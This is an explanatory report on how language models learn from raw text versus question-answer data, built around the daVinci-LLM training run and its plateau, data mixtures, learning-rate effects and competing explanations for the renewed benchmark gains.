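# Can question-answer training data restart AI reasoning progress after raw text stops helping, and what does that mean for forecasts?

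## How models learn from text and from question-answer pairs

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it first on raw text, meaning documents such as web pages, books, papers and code. In some training runs, the model's scores on reasoning tests stop rising even as training on raw text continues. In *DAVINCI-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported that scores rose again after they added question-answer (QA) data, which consists of questions followed by their answers, often with the intermediate steps written out. Whether that is new progress in reasoning depends on what a model learns from each kind of text and on how researchers measure reasoning.

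### Tokens, prediction and loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. For any stretch of text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really does come next:

loss at position *t* = −log *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

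With natural logarithms, the loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. Developers plot the average loss over many positions. After each batch of text, an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published loss values for six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Near the end of its first stretch of training, the largest model had an average loss of 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token. The team then switched to data with more web text and less source code, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next hundred steps. Losses on different data are not comparable, so the increase does not show that the model got worse. For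 the same reason, researchers who switch from raw text to QA data cannot tell from the training loss whether the switch helped, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

### The phases of training

Pretraining is the first and largest phase. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Mid-training follows, with a smaller and more selective data mixture, and used another 1.9 trillion tokens for that model. The proportions vary considerably between models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI that had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and only 100 billion of mid-training, before a short extra stage on long documents.

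"Mid-training" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies the word to any phase between pretraining and post-training. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), Tu, Zhang and colleagues found that some developers use it to mean adding long documents and other languages, while others use it to mean a late change in the learning rate and the data. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining. Here the word covers both a later part of pretraining and a separate phase just after it. It therefore includes the last two trillion of the eight trillion tokens in the daVinci-LLM run, although Qin and colleagues call the whole run pretraining.

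Developers disagree about when to introduce QA data. Ettinger and colleagues kept it out of pretraining because there is often too little of it to matter at that scale, and because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results, which makes the other sources harder to judge. The K2 Team used such material from the start, and nearly 17% of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining corpus consists of problem solutions with explicit reasoning.

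Before post-training, the model is called a base model. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. Many developers then train on pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or another judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the objectives for one small model. Its mid-training uses the ordinary next-token loss, its fine-tuning uses the same loss on the assistant's tokens only, and its reinforcement learning instead uses a reward proportional to the checker's score. The order of these stages can vary. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the team ran reinforcement learning first, on five specialised copies, then merged the copies and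 fine-tuned the result.

### One fact in three forms

The table shows a small example, the speed of sound, in a textbook passage, in a bare QA pair, and in the same pair with its steps written out. Each word, number and arithmetic sign counts as one token, and punctuation doesn't count.

| Form | Training text | Tokens that count towards the loss | The same, with the question masked |
|---|---|---|---|
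| Textbook passage | Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, while light arrives almost at once. | 16 | 16 (no question) |
| Bare pair | Thunder arrives 5 seconds after the flash. How far away was the lightning? 1,715 metres. | 15 | 2 |
| Pair with steps | Thunder arrives 5 seconds after the flash. How far away was the lightning? Light arrives almost at once, so the sound travelled for 5 seconds. Sound covers 343 metres per second, and 5 × 343 = 1,715. The distance is 1,715 metres. | 42 | 29 |

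In the passage, every token is a target, but predicting most of them depends more on knowing English than on knowing physics. Only a few, mainly "343", give the speed of sound. In the bare pair, the model must predict "1,715" immediately after the question. The text doesn't give the speed of sound, so a model that gets the number right by calculation must recall the speed from its parameters and do the multiplication before it writes anything. The pair with steps breaks this hard prediction into easier ones, with "343" following "Sound covers" and "1,715" following "5 × 343 =". Text that spells out intermediate steps is reasoning supervision.

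During training, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of the contrast. Their model receives a starting entity and a list of relations, each leading from one entity to another. In an "atomic" example, the loss counts only the first entity reached. In a reasoning example, it counts every entity along the chain, each predicted from the correct ones before it. The atomic examples cover all the facts, but the reasoning examples cover only some, so the researchers can test whether a model can use a fact in a chain when it has seen that fact only in atomic examples.

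Masking means leaving some tokens out of the loss:

loss = −(sum of log *p* over the tokens that count) ÷ (number of tokens that count)

The model still reads a masked question and uses it to produce the answer, but the training loss no longer counts predictions of the question's own words. Masking matters more when the answer is short. In the bare pair, 13 of the 15 tokens belong to the question, so without a mask most of the training signal comes from predicting the question. In the pair with steps, the question makes up 13 of the 42 tokens.

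Supervised fine-tuning usually masks the prompt, so that only the response counts towards the loss. The usual reasons, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), are that the model should learn to write the response rather than the user's question, and that loss on the prompt can lead it to memorise prompts. Masking may not be the best choice even for fine-tuning. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the question and answer equally in the loss, leaving out only the fixed template tokens. In experiments on five models, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found the best results with a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt and a higher weight on the response.

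Masking the questions seems to matter little in pretraining. Qin and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps on a mixture with 70% QA data and got an average score of 49.14 with questions masked and 48.77 without. They attribute the small difference to good and varied questions. Long answers would also keep the difference small, since questions would then make up a smaller share of the tokens.

### How question-answer data are made

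People write far fewer worked answers than pretraining uses, so developers have a stronger model, called the teacher, write them. Tu and colleagues sort the methods into three families. In distillation, the teacher writes new material from a prompt. In extraction, it pulls existing questions and answers from web pages and cleans them up. In evolution, it turns known problems into new ones over repeated rounds.

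Qin and colleagues distilled one set of question-answer pairs from scientific books. They gave a large Qwen3 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, one passage at a time, with instructions that differed by discipline. For biology, the model had to check that the passage contained the complete answer before writing a question. The question had to make sense to someone without the book, so it could not use phrases such as "the text" or "Figure 1". The model also had to add any reasoning the passage left out, and to return a marker if no valid pair was possible. This produced about 46 billion tokens.

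Rejection sampling starts instead from questions whose answers are already known. The teacher writes a solution, a check compares it with the known answer, and only correct solutions stay in the data. For the thunder question, solutions that end in 1,715 metres would stay. Qin and colleagues used a smaller Qwen3 model in this way on several collections of mathematics and science questions, and kept roughly 20 billion tokens. If the check looks only at the final answer, it accepts solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The method also excludes questions that the teacher never answers correctly.

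The starting questions matter too, because QA data generated from benchmark questions can closely resemble a test without containing any of its questions. The largest QA set in the daVinci-LLM mixture, 138 billion tokens of mathematics, grew from seed questions taken from existing benchmarks such as GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Ettinger and colleagues had a model write 100 new problems modeled on each of the 7,500 in MATH's training set.

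Some developers do not check answers at all. For *K2-Horizon*, the team had two teacher models solve about 250 million mathematics problems, which produced some 1.2 trillion tokens, and removed broken or unfinished outputs but not wrong ones. The training loss treats every token as a label for the text before it, so the team argues that a long solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of correct labels. This gives all tokens equal weight, but benchmarks usually score only the final answer. The team also made QA data without a teacher model by taking web pages and adding questions that a program can answer exactly, such as how often a given letter occurs.

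Before pretraining or mid-training, developers often turn question-answer pairs into plain documents. The K2 Team joined each problem, its reasoning and its answer into one text and removed the special markers that chat models use.

### Four meanings of saturation

Researchers use "saturation" to mean four different things. One is that the loss flattens. For example, in the second stretch of pretraining for the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the loss fell from 1.01 at step 50,000 to 0.98 at the end, over about six trillion tokens.

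A benchmark score can also flatten within a single training run, when more data of the same kind no longer raises it noticeably even though the model still gets many questions wrong. Scores don't always follow the loss. At one checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, scores fell by about 15 points on GSM8K and about 28 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, with no jump in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. It therefore takes many checkpoints, not two or three, to identify a plateau.

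A plateau near a benchmark's maximum is different because the score has little room left to rise. During mid-training, the largest *K2-Horizon* model went from 95.7 to 95.1 on GSM8K, while its score on the much harder AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose from 81.3 to 92.5. The flat GSM8K score therefore doesn't show whether the model was still improving at mathematics. Some benchmarks have a practical maximum below 100% because some of their official answers are wrong. Ettinger and colleagues took this limit into account when they chose their tests.

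Finally, the supply of text can run out. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Developers can repeat documents, but the team cites earlier work in which the returns fell rapidly after a few repeats.

These conditions call for different remedies. A harder test helps when scores are near a benchmark's maximum, but it doesn't fix a shortage of text. A score can also flatten while trillions of tokens remain unused. Whether QA data can restart progress is mostly a question about benchmark scores that flatten within one training run, so "saturation" refers to that from here on unless otherwise noted.

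### Two ways of marking a base model

In likelihood scoring, the researcher supplies the question and a list of possible answers, and computes the probability the model gives each one, without having the model write anything. Suppose the thunder question comes with the options 343, 1,715 and 5,000 metres, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005. The model is scored as correct because the right answer, 1,715, has the highest probability of the three, even though the model would rarely have written it unprompted. Qin and colleagues call this PPL-based evaluation, after perplexity, another measure of how well a model predicts text. They used it for five of their 19 benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

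Ettinger and colleagues use a related measure that ignores the wrong options. It is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure changes gradually as a model improves, which makes it useful for small models whose ordinary scores are no better than chance.

In generative scoring, the model writes an answer, and a program checks the final result or, for coding tasks, runs the code against tests. The model continues from its own words rather than from a correct text, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. Qin and colleagues scored their other 14 benchmarks this way, including GSM8K and MATH, always taking the model's most probable next token. A base model has not been fine-tuned to respond to requests, so the prompts for many of these benchmarks begin with a few solved examples, such as eight for GSM8K and four for MATH.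 The choice of scoring method can change which of two models scores higher.

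## The experiment that added question-answer data after a plateau

DaVinci-LLM is a language model with 3.09 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released it in March 2026 along with its training data, logs and the results of more than 200 comparison runs. They trained it from random parameters on eight trillion tokens, using raw text for the first six trillion and mixing in question-answer (QA) data for the last two trillion. Gains on code and science tests had been slowing before the change, and scores rose sharply after it. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the QA data, because the team changed other parts of the training at the same time.

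### The design of the run

The team tested the model on 19 benchmarks every 5,000 training steps, or about 84 billion tokens at the full batch size. Nine benchmarks cover general knowledge and common sense, three cover programming, and seven cover science and mathematics, which Qin and colleagues group as "science". The overall score is the plain average of all 19, so the general tests make up almost half of it. Some tests overlap. For example, EvalPlus uses the same 164 programming problems as HumanEval but with stricter checks, and two of the science tests are subsets of general ones.

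The stages differed in their data mixture and learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters after each batch. A high rate lets the model change quickly but keeps its parameters jumping around good values, while a lower rate lets them settle.

| Stage | Tokens | Web text | Code | Science and maths text | QA data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 4 trillion | 68.2% | 9.5% | 22.3% | 0% | 0.0003 after a short warm-up |
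| 1-2 | 2 trillion | 55.4% | 11.7% | 32.9% | 0% | falls from 0.0003 to 0.00003 |
| 1-3 (side branch) | – | 51.4% | 13.6% | 34.9% | 0% | 0.00003 |
| 2-1 | 1 trillion | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.00003 after a short warm-up |
| 2-2 | 1 trillion | 18.8% | 2.6% | 8.6% | 70% | 0.00003 |

### Six trillion tokens of raw text

General-knowledge scores flattened within the first trillion tokens. Code and science scores kept rising through four trillion, though more slowly towards the end. Tests within each group showed similar trends, so Qin and colleagues think the difference lies between kinds of ability rather than particular tests. They reasoned that if general knowledge had stopped improving, some of the web text was wasted. At four trillion tokens, they cut web text's share of the training data by almost 13 percentage points and gave most of that to science text. Code and science scores then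 rose faster again, and general-knowledge scores held steady.

Near six trillion tokens, progress in code and science slowed again. The overall average was 39.58, and the model solved 22.0% of the competition problems in MATH, so the scores had plenty of room to rise. The team adjusted the mix again in a side branch, Stage 1-3, with a little less web text and a little more code and science, but this time the scores barely improved. Qin and colleagues concluded that once web, code and science text have together approached saturation, changing their proportions can't restore growth.

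That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The change at six trillion tokens cut web text's share by only four percentage points, about a third as much as the change at four trillion. It added two points each to code and science, whereas the earlier change added more than ten to science. The small effect of this small change doesn't show what a large one would do.

### Two continuations from the same checkpoint

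To measure the value of QA data, Qin and colleagues continued training from the six-trillion-token checkpoint in two ways. Stage 1-3 used raw text, while Stage 2-1 used a mix in which QA data made up 30% of the tokens. The QA branch scored much higher on code and science and slightly higher on general knowledge. The team published curves for both branches but no table of scores for the raw-text branch, so there is no exact figure for the gap.

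The QA branch became the main run. Over one trillion tokens, its average across 19 tests rose 9.02 points, from 39.58 to 48.60. When gains in code and science began to slow again, the team raised the QA share to 70%, and the average rose another 3.12 points over the next trillion tokens, to 51.72. Over the two trillion tokens, the MATH score rose from 22.0 to 62.8, which accounts for more than a sixth of the total rise in the average.

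### How the finished model compares

The finished model had almost the same average score as Olmo 3 7B, which has more than twice as many parameters. It scored well below Qwen3 4B, which is closer to its size. The table gives the base models' scores.

| | daVinci-LLM 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 benchmarks | 51.72 | 51.65 | 58.83 |
| General (9) | 52.96 | 55.13 | 58.60 |
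| Code (3) | 55.99 | 54.42 | 64.39 |
| Science (7) | 48.30 | 45.98 | 56.74 |
| MATH | 62.80 | 39.60 | 50.40 |
| GSM8K | 72.86 | 76.80 | 85.52 |
| MMLU | 62.53 | 66.53 | 75.35 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.50 | 35.70 | 54.10 |
| MMLU-STEM | 53.41 | 60.20 | 75.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.37 | 37.05 | 38.17 |

DaVinci-LLM nearly tied Olmo 3 7B overall, but the larger model scored higher on 14 of the 19 benchmarks. DaVinci-LLM was ahead on MATH, HumanEval, EvalPlus, MMLU-Pro and the science subset of MMLU-Pro. These five benchmarks draw on three sets of questions, because HumanEval and EvalPlus overlap, as do MMLU-Pro and its subset. Without MATH, Olmo 3 7B would lead by 52.3 to 51.1. Against Qwen3 4B, daVinci-LLM was ahead only on MATH and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

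DaVinci-LLM beat Olmo 3 7B by 23 points on MATH but trailed it by four on GSM8K, even though the largest source of its QA data was derived from questions in both benchmarks. A model that had become better at mathematics in general would probably do well on both, so the MATH score is a poor summary of what DaVinci-LLM gained.

### The effect of the share of question-answer data

Qin and colleagues also varied the share of QA data in Stage 2-1 from 10% to 100%. Science scores rose as the share increased. General scores were stable at moderate shares and fell sharply at 100%, when the mix contained no ordinary documents. Code scores improved up to a share of 30% and then dropped steeply.

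The team suspects that coding scores dropped because the QA data lacked variety. About 80% of it was about science and mathematics, and only 26 billion tokens were about code. A run with a high QA share would have repeated the same coding questions many times. It would also have had less ordinary code, which could lower the scores too. A QA share of 70% gave higher average scores than 30% even at this stage, but the team chose 30% to protect the model's coding ability.

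After Stage 2-1, Qin and colleagues compared QA shares of 30%, 50% and 70% for the final stage. The earlier pattern for code reversed, with the highest scores at 70%. They suggest that the balanced mixture in Stage 2-1 had prepared the model to absorb more QA data.

| QA share | Overall after 84 billion tokens | After 252 billion | After 419 billion | Code, 84 to 419 billion | Science, 84 to 419 billion |
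|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46.80 | 46.61 | 46.94 | 47.71 to 47.16 | 40.25 to 40.59 |
| 50% | 47.70 | 48.06 | 48.43 | 49.86 to 49.89 | 41.60 to 43.42 |
| 70% | 48.17 | 49.13 | 49.84 | 49.23 to 52.40 | 42.89 to 45.77 |

This is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the supposed cause goes with a larger effect. The run with 70% QA data had a higher overall score than the run with 30% at each of the three checkpoints, and the gap widened from 1.37 to 2.90 points. By the last checkpoint, the 70% run was more than five points ahead on both code and science but only 0.36 ahead on general knowledge. The 30% run stayed flat throughout.

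The differences are large enough to take seriously, but not by a wide margin. The team doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds. In two other comparisons, the 70% mixture scored 49.66 with a constant learning rate and 48.77 after about 503 billion tokens without masking, so seemingly similar runs can differ by about a point. The code average is especially noisy because two of its three tests use the same 164 problems. On a test of that size, a score of 60% has a sampling error of almost four points, although the error in comparing two models is smaller when both answer the same problems.

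### Why these runs start below the main run

Qin and colleagues describe the three runs in the table as continuing from the main run's checkpoint at the end of Stage 2-1, which had an average score of 48.60. Yet after 84 billion tokens, the 30% run scored 46.80, and even the 70% run was below the checkpoint at 48.17. The team doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison runs may have started from an earlier checkpoint, or from a model trained on an earlier version of the recipe. Several other 500-billion-token comparison runs in the study ended between 46.66 and 47.83, close to the 30% run's score. If all three runs in the table started near 46.8, the 70% run gained about three points. The main run gained almost the same amount, 3.12 points, after its switch to 70%, but it took more tokens.

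The non-QA data could also explain the low start. In the final stage of the main run, 30% of the tokens were not QA data. They were divided between web text, code and science text in proportion to the sizes of the team's collections, so most were web text. If the team used the same split in all three comparison runs, the 30% QA run would have had about 44% web text and 6% code, compared with 10% and 30% in Stage 2-1. That mixture is close to the one in the raw-text stage, so a drop of almost two points would not be surprising. The 50% and 70% QA runs would have had about 31% and 19% web text, which fits their smaller drops.

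If the team started from an earlier checkpoint but otherwise kept the Stage 2-1 mixture, the flat 30% run suggests that a fixed share of QA data stops raising scores within about a trillion tokens. If the team changed the rest of the mixture, the run shows only that 30% QA data could not make up for the return of so much web text. Either way, the scores shouldn't be joined to the main run's curve. The ranking of the three runs is more reliable, provided they had the same starting point.

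### What else changed with the question-answer data

The raw-text and QA branches differed in more than their QA data. Web text made up 51% of the raw-text branch and 10% of the QA branch, and the raw-text branch had less than half the QA branch's share of code. The science text probably differed too. For Stage 2, the team had a large Qwen3 model rewrite mathematical web pages to remove clutter and order the argument more clearly. The team also replaced one set of expanded science papers with another written by the same model. Qin and colleagues list these new versions only for Stage 2, so the raw-text branch probably used the old ones.

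Some of the study's own comparisons show that these differences matter. In one set of runs, the team kept QA data at 30% of the mixture and varied the other ingredients for 500 billion tokens. Runs with 60% code and science text did much better than those with 20% or 40%. The raw-text branch had about 49% code and science text, so part of its disadvantage may come from having too much web text rather than from lacking QA data.

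One of these runs would be a better comparison for the raw-text branch than the one Qin and colleagues chose. Its mix was 50% web text, 30% QA data, 10% code and 10% science text. The raw-text branch had almost the same share of web text, so the two differ mainly in that QA data replaced most of the code and science documents. The team shows this run's scores only on a chart and doesn't compare them with the raw-text branch's scores.

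The effect of the rewritten science text is easier to estimate. In another comparison, the team trained on 500 billion tokens that included either the original or the rewritten mathematics pages. Rewriting raised the MATH score from 38.00 to 45.00, the science average by 1.73 points and the overall average by 0.56. Even the run with the original pages scored 16 points higher on MATH than the model had at the end of the raw-text stage, so the rewriting can't account for the whole rise.

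Rewriting other science text could also raise scores. *Data Darwinism Part I* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a large collection of cleaned and expanded books and papers. After 600 billion tokens, the average score was 2.12 points higher for a 3-billion-parameter model and 2.95 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures can't be subtracted from the 9.02-point gain because the models and tests were different, but they suggest that the new science text made a modest contribution.

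Qin and colleagues do not settle on one cause. When discussing the main run, they attribute the rise to deeper processing of the data, which includes both the rewritten text and the QA data, but when discussing the two branches, they attribute it to the structure of questions and answers. A run with the Stage 2-1 mixture but no QA data would help separate these explanations. The team varied the QA share at that stage but did not go below 10%.

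The last trillion tokens of the main run provide better evidence that QA data helps than the larger rise before them. From Stage 2-1 to Stage 2-2, the team kept the same sources and learning rate but cut code from 30% of the mixture to 2.6% and science text from 30% to 8.6%, while raising web text from 10% to 18.8%. The other comparisons suggest that these changes to the ordinary text should have hurt the model. The average still rose by 3.12 points, and QA data was the only other part of the mixture that grew. Further training alone probably doesn't explain the rise, since gains in code and science scores were already slowing and the 30% comparison run did not improve.

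The evidence that QA data helped is therefore fairly strong for the last 3.12 points and weaker for the 9.02 points before them. It applies only to the whole package of questions, worked solutions, a stronger teacher model and a heavy emphasis on mathematics, because comparing QA shares doesn't separate their effects. In a further test of two kinds of QA data, questions drawn from code mainly helped with programming and questions drawn from web pages mainly helped with science, so the subject matter clearly had some influence.

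### The effect of the learning rate

When the team shifted the mixture towards code and science at four trillion tokens, it also began to lower the learning rate, which fell to a tenth of its original value by six trillion tokens. The lower learning rate might have made code and science scores rise faster even if the mixture had stayed the same.

An open project called Marin saw such an effect while training an 8-billion-parameter model. Early in the run, the team repeatedly lowered the learning rate for a short period and then raised it again, without changing the data mixture. Training loss and loss on similar held-out text fell noticeably each time the rate came down. Loss on some other kinds of text rose, which the team traced to stray spaces at the end of the test documents.

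A high learning rate can delay progress until this phase. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that models trained at higher learning rates improved more in the final phase, as the rate fell to zero, but only by the amount they had fallen behind earlier. Average benchmark scores ended within two points of one another across the learning rates tested. The speed-up in daVinci-LLM after four trillion tokens may include a similar delayed gain, which would make the change of mixture look more effective than it was.

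Developers commonly change the data and the learning rate together. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3, whose reasoning stage used more science, code and synthetic data and also lowered the learning rate faster. Progress in such a stage is hard to attribute to either change.

The learning rate can't explain the gap between daVinci-LLM's two branches, because both trained at 0.00003. It may help explain why the raw-text branch was so flat. By then the model had already received whatever benefit came from lowering the rate, and each further batch changed its parameters only slightly. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* identifies a related problem with saving the best data for last. The model reaches that data when the learning rate is low, which limits how much it can benefit.

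The low learning rate did not prevent learning, since the QA branch gained nine points at the same rate. But the comparison doesn't show that the model had learned all it could from raw text. To test that, the team would have needed to raise the learning rate again, train on more raw text and then lower it a second time. Marin did this with its own model, raising the rate after about 4.8 trillion tokens and training past 11 trillion before lowering it again. But Marin also changed its web data, so its run doesn't isolate the effect of raising the rate.

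Lowering the learning rate further made little difference in daVinci-LLM's final stage. With 70% QA data, gradually lowering it from 0.00003 to 0.000003 gave an average score of 50.00, compared with 49.66 at a constant rate. Code improved by about a point and science did not change. The main run kept the rate constant, so its last gain of 3.12 points did not depend on a further decrease.

Marin also ran experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of the data. Each one lowered the learning rate over a brief stretch of training, and a control run did the same with the ordinary mixture. Replacing 30% of the mixture with high-quality text such as scientific papers or Wikipedia reduced the loss on similar text but did not improve benchmark scores. Splitting the 30% evenly between high-quality text and FLAN, a collection of tasks designed to help models learn from examples in a prompt,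 gave the best scores. With all 30% devoted to FLAN, the model did worse than the control.

These results support the idea that task-like data can help where better documents alone do not. They also show that adding more of it isn't always better, in contrast to the final stage of daVinci-LLM. But the two projects used different data. Marin's team was wary of FLAN's repetitive templates, while much of daVinci-LLM's QA data consists of worked solutions to math problems. When Marin later added synthetic math data at a steady low learning rate, its GSM8K score rose from 50.9 to 61.1 and its MATH score from 18.4 to 21.1. Adding FLAN in the same phase did not improve its MMLU score.

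### Question-answer data in the raw-text stage

DaVinci-LLM had seen many questions and answers before Stage 2. The team's 0% figure for Stage 1 counts only the sources it classified as QA data. The code collection included 171 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model had written about short pieces of code, and 20 billion tokens from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The mathematics collection included 74 billion tokens of web pages that a model had turned into dialogues, such as conversations between a teacher and a student.

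Together these sources contain about 265 billion tokens. In Stage 1, the model trained on 614 billion tokens of code and related text from a collection of 598 billion, so it probably went through most of the coding questions about once. It also trained on more science text than that stage's collection contained, so some of that text was repeated. If the team sampled its sources evenly, the model trained on nearly as much question and dialogue text in Stage 1 as the 300 billion tokens of labelled QA data it trained on in Stage 2-1.

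In Stage 1, questions and dialogues made up less than 5% of the tokens, and the model-written questions were mainly about code. In Stage 2-1, labelled QA data made up 30%, mostly worked problems in mathematics and science. The experiment therefore increased both the share of this kind of data and its focus on the subjects of the tests.

Stage 1 also contained reasoning supervision in ordinary documents, including a 290-billion-token set of scientific papers in which a model had filled in missing steps and explained technical terms. Gains in code and science scores still slowed. Either the papers were too small a part of the mixture, or their written-out reasoning improves these benchmark scores less than written-out solutions to problems do.

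## Four explanations of the renewed growth

Researchers disagree about what question-answer (QA) data does for a model. It might teach a new ability, draw out an ability the model already had, or raise test scores without improving reasoning much. The model could also have had more to learn from raw text, in which case the plateau in the daVinci-LLM run was not a real limit. These explanations lead to different predictions about other tests, further training and larger models.

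### Raw text leaves out the steps of reasoning

Qin and colleagues think the model needed something more raw text could not provide. A question sets a target, and a worked answer gives practice in the steps towards it. Experts who write for other experts skip steps and assume background knowledge. *Data Darwinism Part I* calls the result a learnability gap, meaning that a text can be full of information and still be hard for a model to learn from. Qin and colleagues found that raw scientific text barely improved scores, even after filtering. When they had models clean up the text and then fill in the missing reasoning and explanations, the average score rose by 1.36 points, 0.98 of which came from the second step.

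*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) makes a similar argument in terms of probability. It treats text on the web as a compressed record of someone's thinking, most of which never reaches the page. If X is the text and Z is the thinking behind it, then

p(X) = Σ p(Z) · p(X | Z), summed over every possible Z

A model that sees only X must predict it without the line of thought, Z, that produced it. For example, a news report that lightning struck 1,715 metres away does not show the multiplication behind that figure. If the training text includes Z, the model can learn separately how to think through a problem and how the conclusion follows from that thinking. This argument applies to any text that spells out its steps, whether or not it begins with a question.

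In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that early exposure to reasoning data creates a foundation that later fine-tuning can't fully replace. The group, led from NVIDIA, compared models pretrained with and without such data. They reject the "catch-up" hypothesis, that more fine-tuning can make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining, and the "overfitting" hypothesis, that such data makes a model too specialised to benefit from later training. They think reasoning data improves how the model represents abstract and logical structures, which helps across subjects. Their argument is directly relevant to daVinci-LLM because most of its QA data comes from the same NVIDIA collection as their largest reasoning dataset.

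Under this explanation, a model could still learn the same ability from raw text, because a large corpus includes many textbooks and proofs with worked steps. But it might learn so slowly that another trillion tokens makes no noticeable difference.

### The model could already reason

Another explanation is that raw text had already given the model the ability, and QA data taught it to use that ability when asked, which researchers call elicitation. Yang (2026) argues in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that very small datasets can have this effect. In that work, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 to 15 of 30 problems), and its score on a 500-problem version of MATH rose from 84.0% to 92.6%.

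Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. About half the answers in the smaller set were wrong, so the model can't have relied on learning correct solutions. Yang concludes that the examples taught it to write out reasoning it had already learned to do in pretraining on proofs, code and scientific arguments.

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe how a model could have an ability but not use it. A quarterly report places figures from successive periods side by side but contains no request to compute a growth rate. A model may see many such comparisons and still fail to compute the rate when asked. QA data connects the request to the calculation. Tu and colleagues similarly describe QA data in mid-training as a warm-up for later tasks.

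Yang agrees with Akter and colleagues that pretraining limits what later training can achieve, but they disagree about what the pretraining data must contain. Yang thinks the implicit reasoning in ordinary text can create the ability to reason, while Akter and colleagues think explicit reasoning data adds something essential.

Yang's experiment doesn't settle this, because the Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned, so some of its ability may have come from earlier QA data. Elicitation should also work quickly, as it did in Yang's experiment, whereas the daVinci-LLM run with 70% QA data was still improving after more than 400 billion tokens. A smaller model may need more practice, but such a long rise looks more like learning than elicitation.

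### The training data resemble the tests

Scores can also rise because a model has practised the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task", which means using knowledge about a test's tasks during training. It differs from leaking the test questions, and they don't consider it cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped the runners who had access to it and later became common practice. They worry that scores become misleading when one model has practised and another hasn't.

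On MMLU, for example, a model usually has to give the letter of one of four options. It may have learned the right answer but have trouble matching it to the letter. Training on multiple-choice questions can then raise its score without adding any knowledge.

DaVinci-LLM's training data included problems derived from GSM8K and MATH and a 12-billion-token set of questions in the style of MMLU, which gave the model plenty of relevant practice. The definition of training on the test task also covers choosing data by its effect on benchmarks, and Qin and colleagues chose their mixtures using the same benchmarks on which they judged the final model. They accept part of this explanation, noting that QA data trains a model to turn questions into explicit answers.

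Changes in a model's output habits can have a large effect on its benchmark scores. Li and colleagues saw their model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fall by almost half to 25.14 during further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the team had left the end-of-text marker out of the loss. When they included the marker and used the same training data, the model scored 66.44. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the model had lost its ability to reason. QA data, in which every answer has a clear end, could produce some of its gains by teaching the model to stop after answering.

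Measurement and elicitation are easy to confuse because in both cases the model had much of the necessary knowledge before it saw the QA data. But an elicited ability should help with any task that requires it, while practice with a test's format should help little on other tasks.

### Raw text had more to teach

DaVinci-LLM may have plateaued because of the particular text it was trained on, its small size and its low learning rate, rather than because of a limit of raw text. In that case, QA data would be a fast way to restart progress, but not the only one.

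*Data Darwinism Part I* offers some support. Qin and colleagues found that the advantage of their processed books and papers was still growing at the end of training. Documents can therefore keep raising scores without being turned into questions. But many of these documents included the added reasoning, so the result also supports the idea that explicit steps teach something new.

Yang gives another reason to doubt that raw text was exhausted. Standard pretraining treats documents as independent and misses the connections between them, such as those between a research paper and the code that implements it. In Yang's experiments, a model learned to write a related document from a given one, without a stronger teacher, and its output was used as extra training text. This worked better than repeating the original documents and closed as much as 60% of the gap to a model with access to 20 times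 as much unique text.

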